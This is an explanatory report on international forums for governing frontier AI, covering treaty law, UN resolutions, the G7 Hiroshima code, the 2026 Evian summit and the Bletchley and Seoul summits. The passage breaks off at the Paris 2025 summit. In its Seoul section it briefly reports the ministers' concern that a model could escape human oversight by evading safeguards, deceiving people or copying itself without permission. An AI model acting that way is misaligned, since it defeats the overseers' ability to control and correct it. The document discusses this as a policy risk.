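# International forums for governing frontier AI: who takes part and what is legally binding

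## What the forums are and when an international commitment is legally binding

A government concerned about a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can raise the matter in several international forums. A forum here is any standing or recurring setting in which governments discuss or agree on rules for AI. The forums differ in who takes part and in what they produce, which ranges from press statements to texts that are legally binding on states.

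The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Since 2023 the G7 has run the Hiroshima Process, which consists of guiding principles, a code of conduct for AI developers and a framework for reporting on it. A series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached New Delhi in 2026, brings together the governments and companies that each host invites. The United States and China also talk directly, and Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. All 193 United Nations member states can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting first held in July 2026. It receives a yearly report from a 40-member Scientific Panel. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European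 Union, has drawn up a convention on AI. States signed the founding agreement of the newest forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026.

A forum's legal standing covers both the kind of legal act that founded it and the legal effect of what it produces. One can be binding when the other is not. For example, a treaty established the UN, but most of what the UN General Assembly adopts is advisory.

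### Treaties and how a state joins one

No world legislature makes rules for states. Their obligations generally come from agreements they have made, usually treaties, or from customary law, which grows out of settled state practice. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever the document is called. A company cannot be a party, so a promise that an AI developer makes at a summit does not meet the definition. The definition also excludes spoken agreements and agreements with international organisations, but Article 3 preserves any legal force they have.

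Lawyers usually read the words "governed by international law" as requiring that the parties intend to create legal rights and duties. Two governments can sign a written plan and fully mean to follow it without that intention. Their text is then a political commitment, and a government that drops it may lose trust but breaches no treaty. Agreed texts that guide conduct in this way, including most declarations and codes, are called soft law.

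The Convention has been in force since 1980, and United Nations treaty records list 119 parties. The United States is not a party because it signed in 1970 but never ratified. Its absence matters less because much of the text codifies customary law that already bound states, according to the trade-law database LegaCarta.

Whether a commitment is legally binding also depends on who makes it. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can conclude a treaty by virtue of their office. Anyone else, such as a technology minister or the director of a national AI safety institute, needs a document called full powers, unless the circumstances show that the states concerned meant to do without one. If an unauthorised person signs, the act has no legal effect until the state confirms it. A legal commitment could therefore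 arise most easily at a leaders' meeting, perhaps even by accident.

A state normally passes through three steps before a treaty binds it. The first is signature, which is sometimes enough if the treaty so provides or the negotiating states so agreed (Article 12). More often the state must also ratify the treaty. In the meantime, Article 18 only requires the signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. For example, if states signed a treaty capping the size of AI training runs, a signatory that rushed through an enormous run before ratifying would face a plausible claim that it had breached this duty, but one that only failed to set up the inspectorate the treaty called for probably would not.

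Ratification is the second step, in which a state declares to the other states that it consents to be bound by the treaty. The state usually completes this step by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. The Convention uses the word for this international act, though people often use it for a vote in parliament. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for that state, so parties to the same treaty may have somewhat different obligations. The reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

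The last step is entry into force, which happens when the treaty's own conditions are met, commonly a set number of ratifications. If the treaty sets no conditions, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound (Article 24). A state can therefore ratify a treaty and still not be a party to it, because too few others have ratified. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime (Article 25). Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and cannot cite their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27).

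### Why the form of a document does not decide

Many texts on AI have titles such as "statement", "communiqué" or "summary". International courts have refused to conclude from such a title alone that a text is not legally binding.

In a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the continental shelf of the Aegean Sea, the International Court of Justice (1978), the UN's principal court, considered whether a joint communiqué was legally binding. The two prime ministers had met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and issued the communiqué directly to the press. Nobody had signed or initialled it. It recorded their decision that the Court should resolve the dispute, and Greece relied partly on it when bringing the case in August 1976. Turkey argued that a joint communiqué is not an agreement under international law, and that even if this one were, at least Turkey would have had to ratify it.

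The judges knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being an international agreement. To decide whether this one was, they looked at its terms and the circumstances in which the two governments had drawn it up. Three facts counted against Greece. In diplomatic notes early in 1975, Turkey had been willing to go to the Court only jointly, under a special agreement defining the issues. The communiqué moved up the date of a meeting of experts on the continental shelf, which is hard to reconcile with an unconditional commitment already made. Until it filed its case, Greece had never cited the communiqué as giving it a right to go to the Court alone. The Court found by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction, but left open what other effects the communiqué might have between the two countries.

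The International Court of Justice applied the same test in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994) and reached the opposite result. The two states disputed several islands, some shoals and a sea boundary, and the King of Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. In December 1990, after a Gulf summit in Doha, the foreign ministers of all three countries signed a short document headed "Minutes". It reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi mediation until May 1991 and allowed the parties to submit the matter to the Court after that. Qatar did so in July 1991.

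Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of a meeting. Its foreign minister said he had been prepared to sign only a political understanding, not a legal commitment, because Bahrain's constitution required a law before any treaty on territory could take effect. The Court found it unnecessary to consider what either minister had intended, because both had signed a text recording commitments that their governments accepted. The Bahraini minister could not reinterpret it afterwards as a political understanding. Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the document with the UN. The Court replied that registration affects whether a party can invoke an agreement before UN bodies, but not whether the agreement is binding. Fifteen judges agreed and one dissented.

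Together, the two judgments mean that intention is judged by the words and the setting, and that a politician's later account of what he intended carries little weight against them. The International Court of Justice also contrasted the Doha minutes with those of an earlier committee of the three countries, which had only recounted discussions and summarised points of agreement and disagreement. A chair's summary of an AI meeting normally resembles the committee's minutes. It would begin to resemble the Doha minutes if ministers signed it and it listed what their governments had undertaken to do.

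A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1919 Denmark wanted other powers to recognise its sovereignty over the whole of Greenland. On 14 July its envoy told the Norwegian foreign minister, Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen and trusted Norway to make no trouble over Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen replied orally, recording in his own minute that "the Norwegian Government would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". Norway declined to confirm this in writing in 1921, and in July 1931 it proclaimed the occupation of part of Eastern Greenland. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled against Norway in 1933 by 12 votes to 2. The Court considered it beyond dispute that such a reply binds a foreign minister's country when he gives it on behalf of his government, in response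 to a foreign diplomat's request and on a matter within his province (judgment reproduced by WorldCourts).

The judges took Ihlen's words as a promise not to contest Danish sovereignty and not to occupy any of the land, rather than as recognition of that sovereignty. The promise did not decide the case, since the Court had already found that Denmark held title through its own exercise of authority. Still, the principle applies to any meeting of leaders. An oral understanding between two presidents, such as those from the Trump–Xi meetings, could be binding if the other side could prove what was said and the words amounted to a definite promise rather than a general assurance of goodwill.

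A commitment can also be legally binding without being enforceable in court. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, which is why Greece and Qatar each had to argue about the status of a document. An AI treaty without a clause on disputes would still bind its parties, but an injured party could well have no court to go to.

### What United Nations resolutions can do

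Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly can discuss almost any international question, but its power over states is mainly to make recommendations. Articles 10 to 14 allow it to recommend principles on disarmament, initiate studies that encourage the development of international law, and recommend ways of settling a situation peacefully. While the Security Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make a recommendation on it unless the Council asks for one. A state that votes for a resolution on AI safety and then ignores it does not violate the Charter by that act alone.

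The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's internal affairs. Article 17 empowers it to approve the UN's budget and divide the expenses among the members, who must then pay them. A member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not help falling behind. Article 22 allows the Assembly to create subsidiary bodies. Frowein (1989) explains that organisations need such powers because they all have to make some decisions, for example on budget and staff, and that in this respect their law works like the constitutional or administrative law of a state. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* also distinguishes resolutions that regulate the organisation itself, which bind automatically, from resolutions about relations between states, which in principle do not.

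In Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and decided how often the Dialogue meets. This settles those points within the UN, but the Assembly only encouraged governments to contribute money.

Recommendations can gain legal force over time. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, a resolution may acquire some legal status, depending on who adopted it, its form and its content. For example, states later wrote much of the General Assembly's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights into treaties. But states ratify those treaties rather than the declaration itself, and this process may take decades or never happen.

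Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that all 193 UN members must carry out, as they agree to do in Article 25 of the Charter. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Except on procedure, a decision needs nine votes and, under Article 27, the concurrence of the permanent members, so each of the five has a veto. The United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, could therefore each block a Council rule on frontier AI.

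Governments disagree about which Security Council resolutions are binding. In March 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2728, on a ceasefire in Gaza, with 14 votes in favour and the United States abstaining. According to *Binding or Not?* (2024), the United States then called the resolution non-binding, while China and Mozambique maintained that Security Council resolutions are binding. The Guide to Humanitarian Law says that only resolutions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace, are binding. Article 25 contains no such restriction, which supports the view that the Council's decisions are binding even outside Chapter VII. But Article 25 covers only "decisions", and a resolution can also contain appeals and recommendations, so whether it is binding depends on its wording, much as it did with the Brussels communiqué.

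### A ladder of legal force

The table lists the usual products of international meetings, ranked roughly by how far they bind a state's own conduct, from weakest to strongest.

| Product | Who stands behind it | Usual legal effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral understanding | The leaders or ministers who spoke | None, unless it is a definite promise by someone able to commit the state | The Trump–Xi understandings |
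| Chair's statement or co-chairs' summary | Only those who led the meeting | None for the other participants | The co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue |
| Declaration or code | The governments that endorsed it | Political commitment (soft law) | The Hiroshima Process code of conduct |
| General Assembly resolution | The Assembly, by vote or by consensus | Recommendation to states, decision within the UN | Resolution 79/325 |
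| Signed treaty awaiting ratification | The signatories | Duty not to defeat its object and purpose | Any treaty still short of the ratifications it needs |
| Treaty in force | The parties | Duty to perform it in good faith | The UN Charter |

The rows are starting positions. Ihlen's answer belongs in the first row by its form, but the Permanent Court gave it the effect of the last. The Doha minutes looked like something from the second row. A binding Security Council decision has no row because it is not itself a treaty, though it takes its force from one, the UN Charter.

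Adopting a declaration by consensus does not make it legally binding, however many governments take part. Consensus means that a text is adopted without a vote because no state formally objects, and it shows how widely governments accept the text.

The ranking also leaves out how demanding each text is, so anyone comparing two AI agreements has to read their specific commitments as well as check their legal status. A treaty in force may require its parties only to cooperate where they think it appropriate, while a code with no legal force may specify which tests a developer should run before releasing a model.

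### The four parts of inclusiveness

Inclusiveness means how many states have a seat and how much each can shape the agenda and the text. Counting delegations shows only how many states take part, so it helps to measure four things separately.

At its simplest, taking part means having a seat. Forums differ in how many states may attend and whether they do so by right or at a host's invitation. A state that attends by invitation may not be invited the following year. A state may also have a seat without a vote, as when the Security Council lets a non-member join a discussion that specially affects it.

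Next is influence over the agenda, which can be measured by who picks the topics and who writes the first draft. Every UN member has a seat in the Global Dialogue, but under resolution 79/325 two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, identify the main topics and draft the summary. The President of the General Assembly appoints them. The other 191 governments can lobby the co-chairs.

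A forum's decision rule determines how many states must agree and which of them can block a decision. In the General Assembly, each member has one vote. If all 193 voted, an ordinary resolution would need 97 votes, and one on an important question, such as the budget, would need two-thirds, or 129. The Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of its five permanent members can veto. Under consensus, any state present can block a text. That power may matter more to a small country than its one vote among 193, if it can withstand the other states' displeasure.

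Finally, governments need money for travel and officials who know enough about AI to negotiate. The Global Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. The UN General Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to support developing countries' travel through voluntary contributions, and it told the Secretary-General to find staff for the Dialogue within existing resources. A poor country therefore has a right to attend for as long as the Dialogue runs, but depends on donors each year to pay for its travel. The Dialogue is not permanent, and the Assembly may decide in the session that opens in September 2027 whether to continue it. Speaking time is also limited, since five-minute speeches by all 193 governments would take about sixteen hours.

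None of these four measures correlates with whether a commitment is legally binding. The Doha minutes bound Qatar and Bahrain, although only three ministers were present. The G7 is almost as small, but its Hiroshima code binds no one. Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, but a resolution addressed to states is usually only a recommendation, whereas the UN Charter binds all 193 members. The Security Council departs furthest from the idea that a binding rule needs the consent of those it binds, because most of the countries that must carry out its decisions have no seat on it when it makes them.

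## The case for a small group: the G7

Supporters of handling frontier AI in the G7 point out that many of its developers are based in member countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and France and Canada have smaller developers in Mistral and Cohere. The governments that can regulate these companies already meet several times a year, have broadly similar legal systems and cooperate on finance and cybersecurity. Supporters conclude that these seven governments can quickly agree on a detailed text, which other countries can join later.

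President Macron, who hosted the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026, added a security argument. He wanted democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI to keep it from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who might use it against their societies, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. By that reasoning, excluding China is one reason to use the G7.

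Some of the G7's work is more detailed than anything 193 delegations would probably negotiate. Germany and Italy, for example, drew up the minimum contents of an inventory of an AI system's components, which were released in mid-May 2026 (G7 cybersecurity officials, 2026). Such an inventory helps the system's users find vulnerabilities quickly.

### A group without a charter

The G7 began in 1975 as a meeting of six leaders, and Canada joined a year later. It has no founding treaty, charter or secretariat. The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it proposes the agenda, prepares the drafts and chooses the guests. Between summits, the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts, which need the agreement of every member.

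The G7 has no power to bind its members or other countries. The seven governments could sign a treaty with one another, but they have not used the G7 to make one on AI. Because the group is informal, it can act quickly, but each new presidency can drop what the last one started. France held the presidency in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7's leaders launched the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023 and published eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct that October. The code sets out eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Before releasing a model, a developer should check for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using both its own tests and independent ones, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. After release,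 it should watch for vulnerabilities and misuse and deal with them. It should publish what the model can and cannot do, share information about incidents with governments and other companies, and disclose its risk management policies. It should also protect its models against theft and, where feasible, make AI-generated content identifiable, for instance with watermarks. The remaining actions concern safety research, work on problems such as health and climate, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

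The G7 code covers its subjects in detail but sets no level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. It also leaves each jurisdiction to apply the actions in its own way. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same system.

The original code also gave outsiders no way to see who was following it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 designed a reporting framework, tested it with volunteer companies and finished it that December, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The G7 has no staff of its own, so it assigned the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich democracies, to run the framework. The OECD launched it in February 2025.

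A company that takes part answers a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions fall under seven themes that together cover the eleven actions (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*). The company describes its own practices and faces no penalty under the framework for an incomplete answer. In May 2026 the OECD released version 2.0, which combines tick-boxes with free text so that readers can compare companies more easily. Some of its questions differ depending on whether a firm builds models, builds applications or only uses them, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*.

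Participation has grown slowly. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) counts 19 organisations in the first batch of April 2025. The OECD had published 25 reports by the end of that year, and it received 31 under version 2.0 of the framework between June and September 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to take part when the framework began. Japanese organisations accounted for seven of the first 19 participants and seven of the 31 reports.

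More companies have promised reports than have filed them. According to Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, 56 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon, joined the process when the G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. Only 31 reports had been filed by the end of September, so at least 25 of those companies had not yet filed. The OECD will still use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

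The reporting organisations also vary. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) found that 26 of the 31 build or deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The agents' uses include customer service, legal research and online marketplaces, and at least one respondent is a micro-enterprise. Of the 26, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools and data an agent can reach. The framework's main use so far is to allow comparisons like these, which do not show whether the code has changed what companies do.

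Most of this mixture is deliberate. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reported that the OECD designed version 2.0 to attract small and medium-sized firms in particular. But for someone worried about frontier AI, one full report from a company training the next frontier model would matter more than another thirty from small firms.

Governments outside the G7 can join the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the spirit of the process. It began in May 2024, and Kenya, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined that year. By August 2026 its membership list had 69 countries and the European Union, but 34 members took part in its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, with Brazil as an observer, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*. A parallel Partners' Community admits companies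 and other organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the United Nations Development Programme.

The Friends Group is the best evidence that others will join later. But joining it creates no legal duty, and its members had no part in adopting the principles and code they endorsed, because both were finished before the group existed.

### The OECD Recommendation and the G20

The Hiroshima Process builds on an older text, the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the organisation adopted in May 2019 and revised in 2024. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI, covering matters such as human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments on subjects such as research, skills and international cooperation. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue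 harm.

Unlike the G7, the OECD was founded by a treaty, the 1960 OECD Convention. Under Article 5, the organisation's decisions normally bind all members, but its recommendations do not. The members chose a recommendation for AI, so a government can ignore it without breaking the law, although the other members expect it to try to follow it. The OECD publishes an index of countries' progress in carrying out the recommendation. Non-members can also adhere to it, as Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have.

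The OECD Recommendation has had wide influence for a text that is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use definitions of an AI system close to the OECD's. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted the Recommendation, the leaders of the G20 welcomed AI principles drawn from it, which they described as non-binding. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Its members include China, India and Russia, so principles negotiated mainly by rich democracies gained the support of governments outside the OECD. Governments agree to broad principles easily, though, and the G20 has never adopted anything like the Hiroshima code's instructions to developers.

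The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has scheduled the leaders' summit for 14 and 15 December in Doral, near Miami. A year before the summit, the US government chose less regulation, energy supply and new technologies as its priorities, so new controls on frontier AI are unlikely. President Trump announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a G20 member. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

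### Evian and the problem of access

In the week before the Evian summit, the US government barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the country, from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. To comply, Anthropic took both models offline for every customer, as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. America's allies lost a defensive tool as well as a commercial product, because Mythos is designed to find flaws in software so that its owners can repair them.

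The order made the other six G7 members outsiders. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the need to "build out and diversify". Macron accepted that such models could be dangerous but criticised the restrictions as too nationalist, according to Financial Express. The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic announced the general release of a successor to Fable 5 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

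At Evian, from 15 to 17 June, the leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" that could provide a way around the restrictions. Approved countries or companies would get access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Its supporters thus wanted the G7 to guarantee access as well as control risk. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* described the scheme as still under discussion on the last day. The leaders left it out of their growth statement, which covered frontier AI.

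That statement, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), devotes one paragraph to frontier models. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the models' opportunities and risks, including those for the financial sector. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. None of this requires developers to do anything. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leaders' summit texts don't mention the Hiroshima Process. The G7's digital ministers had praised the process's reporting framework less than three weeks earlier.

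The heads of the leading AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch on 17 June. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition that would shape international rules and standards for AI, according to two people who described the closed meeting to CNBC. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum on testing. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Canada backed the coalition but that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

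The proposal makes sense because any rule for frontier models needs the participation of the country where most of the leading developers are, but it also asked other governments to accept the leadership of the one that had just cut them off. The United States gathered a larger group the following week, when 34 other countries signed its Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington. However, Tanner and colleagues describe the statement as pro-growth, and signing it is not the same as joining a coalition to set common rules.

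Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) argues that the seven economies are still large enough to have influence, but can use it only if they share core values, trust each other and keep no subject off the table. It attributes the modest results to the absence of all three conditions since Trump returned to office. France built the agenda around what Washington would accept, leaving out broad rules for digital technology, among other subjects.

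### The October proposal for an expert group

France tried again in the autumn with a narrower idea. The digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the security of frontier models, and France issued a chair's statement afterwards. It covers risks from cybersecurity problems, from unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, and from misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed precautions for every stage of a model's development, including before release. 春夏冬 notes that the statement favours existing bodies over a new institution, including the OECD, the Hiroshima reporting framework and the international standards organisations.

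One option in the statement is a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the four G7 working groups that already deal with parts of the problem across its digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy work. If a frontier model proved able to break into banks, for example, the matter might fall under all four. According to the statement, however, members had only been able to examine this option as one of several.

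France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that at two ministerial meetings, in September and October, she had sought commitments to a group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. The United States would not join the other six in a joint statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which summarised a report by Politico Europe. A White House official called the plan vaguely defined and said it risked creating unnecessary bureaucracy. The October text is therefore only a chair's statement. As of early December the G7 has not created the group, but France planned to return to the talks that month, its last in the presidency.

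Meanwhile, Macron pursued part of the agenda outside the G7. On 9 November he brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online, and issued the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The participants promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing frameworks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Finland, which is not in the G7, also supported the call. The developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut models down, but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

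These events weaken the claim that a small group agrees quickly. The Hiroshima code took five months in 2023, when no member objected to the project. In 2026 six members wanted a joint statement on a modest coordinating body, but the United States refused, which prevented it. The other six could not go ahead alone and expect the same result, because the strongest developers in the group are American. A small group has fewer governments that can block a text, but that does not help when the most important member is unwilling.

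### What the countries outside get

Critics also object that countries left out of the G7 have no reason to comply with what it decides. Its defenders can answer that non-members can take part in some of its work. In 2026 France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to send representatives to the sherpas' preparatory meetings, and it divided the summit's results into nine declarations so that each partner could choose which to support. All five backed the declaration on children's safety online. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also backed the growth statement, which includes a paragraph on frontier AI, while Brazil and India did not. A developer in any country can also follow the Hiroshima code and submit a report, whatever groups its government belongs to.

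The answer is stronger for companies than for governments. A firm in Nairobi or São Paulo can use the same questionnaire as one in San Francisco, and customers can compare the results. But a partner government can take part only if the host invites it. Chatham House reports that France invited Kenya instead of South Africa in 2026 after Trump threatened to stay away if South Africa attended. When the digital ministers met in October, the five partner countries joined only the discussion on protecting children, while the G7 members and the OECD discussed the security of frontier AI without them.

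Access to the models would give governments a better reason to comply than a seat at a preparatory meeting. A government that needs American AI to protect its banks and power grid might well accept common rules on security and incident reporting in return. Something like the trusted-partners scheme could offer that exchange, but only if partners believed that the United States would not withdraw the models at a week's notice. After June, Canada and France would want that assurance as much as Kenya would.

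## The case for summits that widen by invitation: Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The host government of an AI summit chooses whom to invite, so it can bring together American and Chinese ministers and the companies that build the models without first negotiating rules of membership. Supporters of the summits also expect participation to widen from one meeting to the next, because a government can endorse a finished text months later without ratifying anything. New Zealand, for example, joined the first summit's declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the meeting, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

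The published lists of endorsers support the claim about growth, although some of the most important governments have dropped out and come back.

| Text | Countries on the list | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
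| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European Union endorsed all five texts. The Bletchley figure leaves out New Zealand, which joined later.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Every country that attended endorsed the declaration, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included all the G7 countries, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The G7 had published its Hiroshima code the month before, without China.

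In the declaration's central passage, the governments warned that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because a model fails to do what its makers intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for testing their most powerful systems.

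The governments themselves promised less. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and write their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". The declaration has no provisions on ratification or entry into force, and the British government published it as a policy paper. Under the test the International Court of Justice applied to the Brussels communiqué, this wording suggests a political commitment.

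### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders from the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU met by video, according to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Mexico and New Zealand were new to the list. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not endorse this one, and no reason appears in either Seoul text.

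The ministers described severe risks more precisely than participants did at any other summit in the series. One risk was that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. Another was that a model could escape human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody reduced them. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

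Both Seoul texts are soft law. The leaders wrote of their "shared intent", and the ministers described what they "plan to" do. The texts are not treaties, although the Australian government describes the countries as having signed them.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most concrete promises in Seoul came from companies. On the first day, 16 of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the two host governments had secured. The leaders only "note" the commitments in their declaration. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung from South Korea; two organisations from the United Arab Emirates; and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

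Zhipu therefore accepted the same text as its American competitors, although the Chinese government endorsed neither of the Seoul declarations. This may be the best evidence for the summit format. A treaty could not have secured Zhipu's agreement directly, because companies cannot join treaties.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would handle severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, shows how such a framework should work:

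1. The company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them. It explains how it chose them and gives examples, and it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed one.
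3. It states how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, it will "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

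Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company might train it to refuse such requests and test it again. If testers can still get the instructions, the company has promised to stop developing the model and not to release it, so keeping it for internal use would not be enough.

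Unlike the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments require a danger threshold, but each company sets its own. Its home government contributes to that choice only "as appropriate", and the company can change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but it should share more with trusted parties such as its home government. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the summits' scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

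Companies could also join without a new negotiation. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in the week before the Paris summit. That brought the total to 20 companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 that had published a framework by December 2025, none of them Chinese.

### Paris, February 2025

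France and India co-chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. France called it the AI Action Summit, while Britain had called the first the AI Safety Summit.

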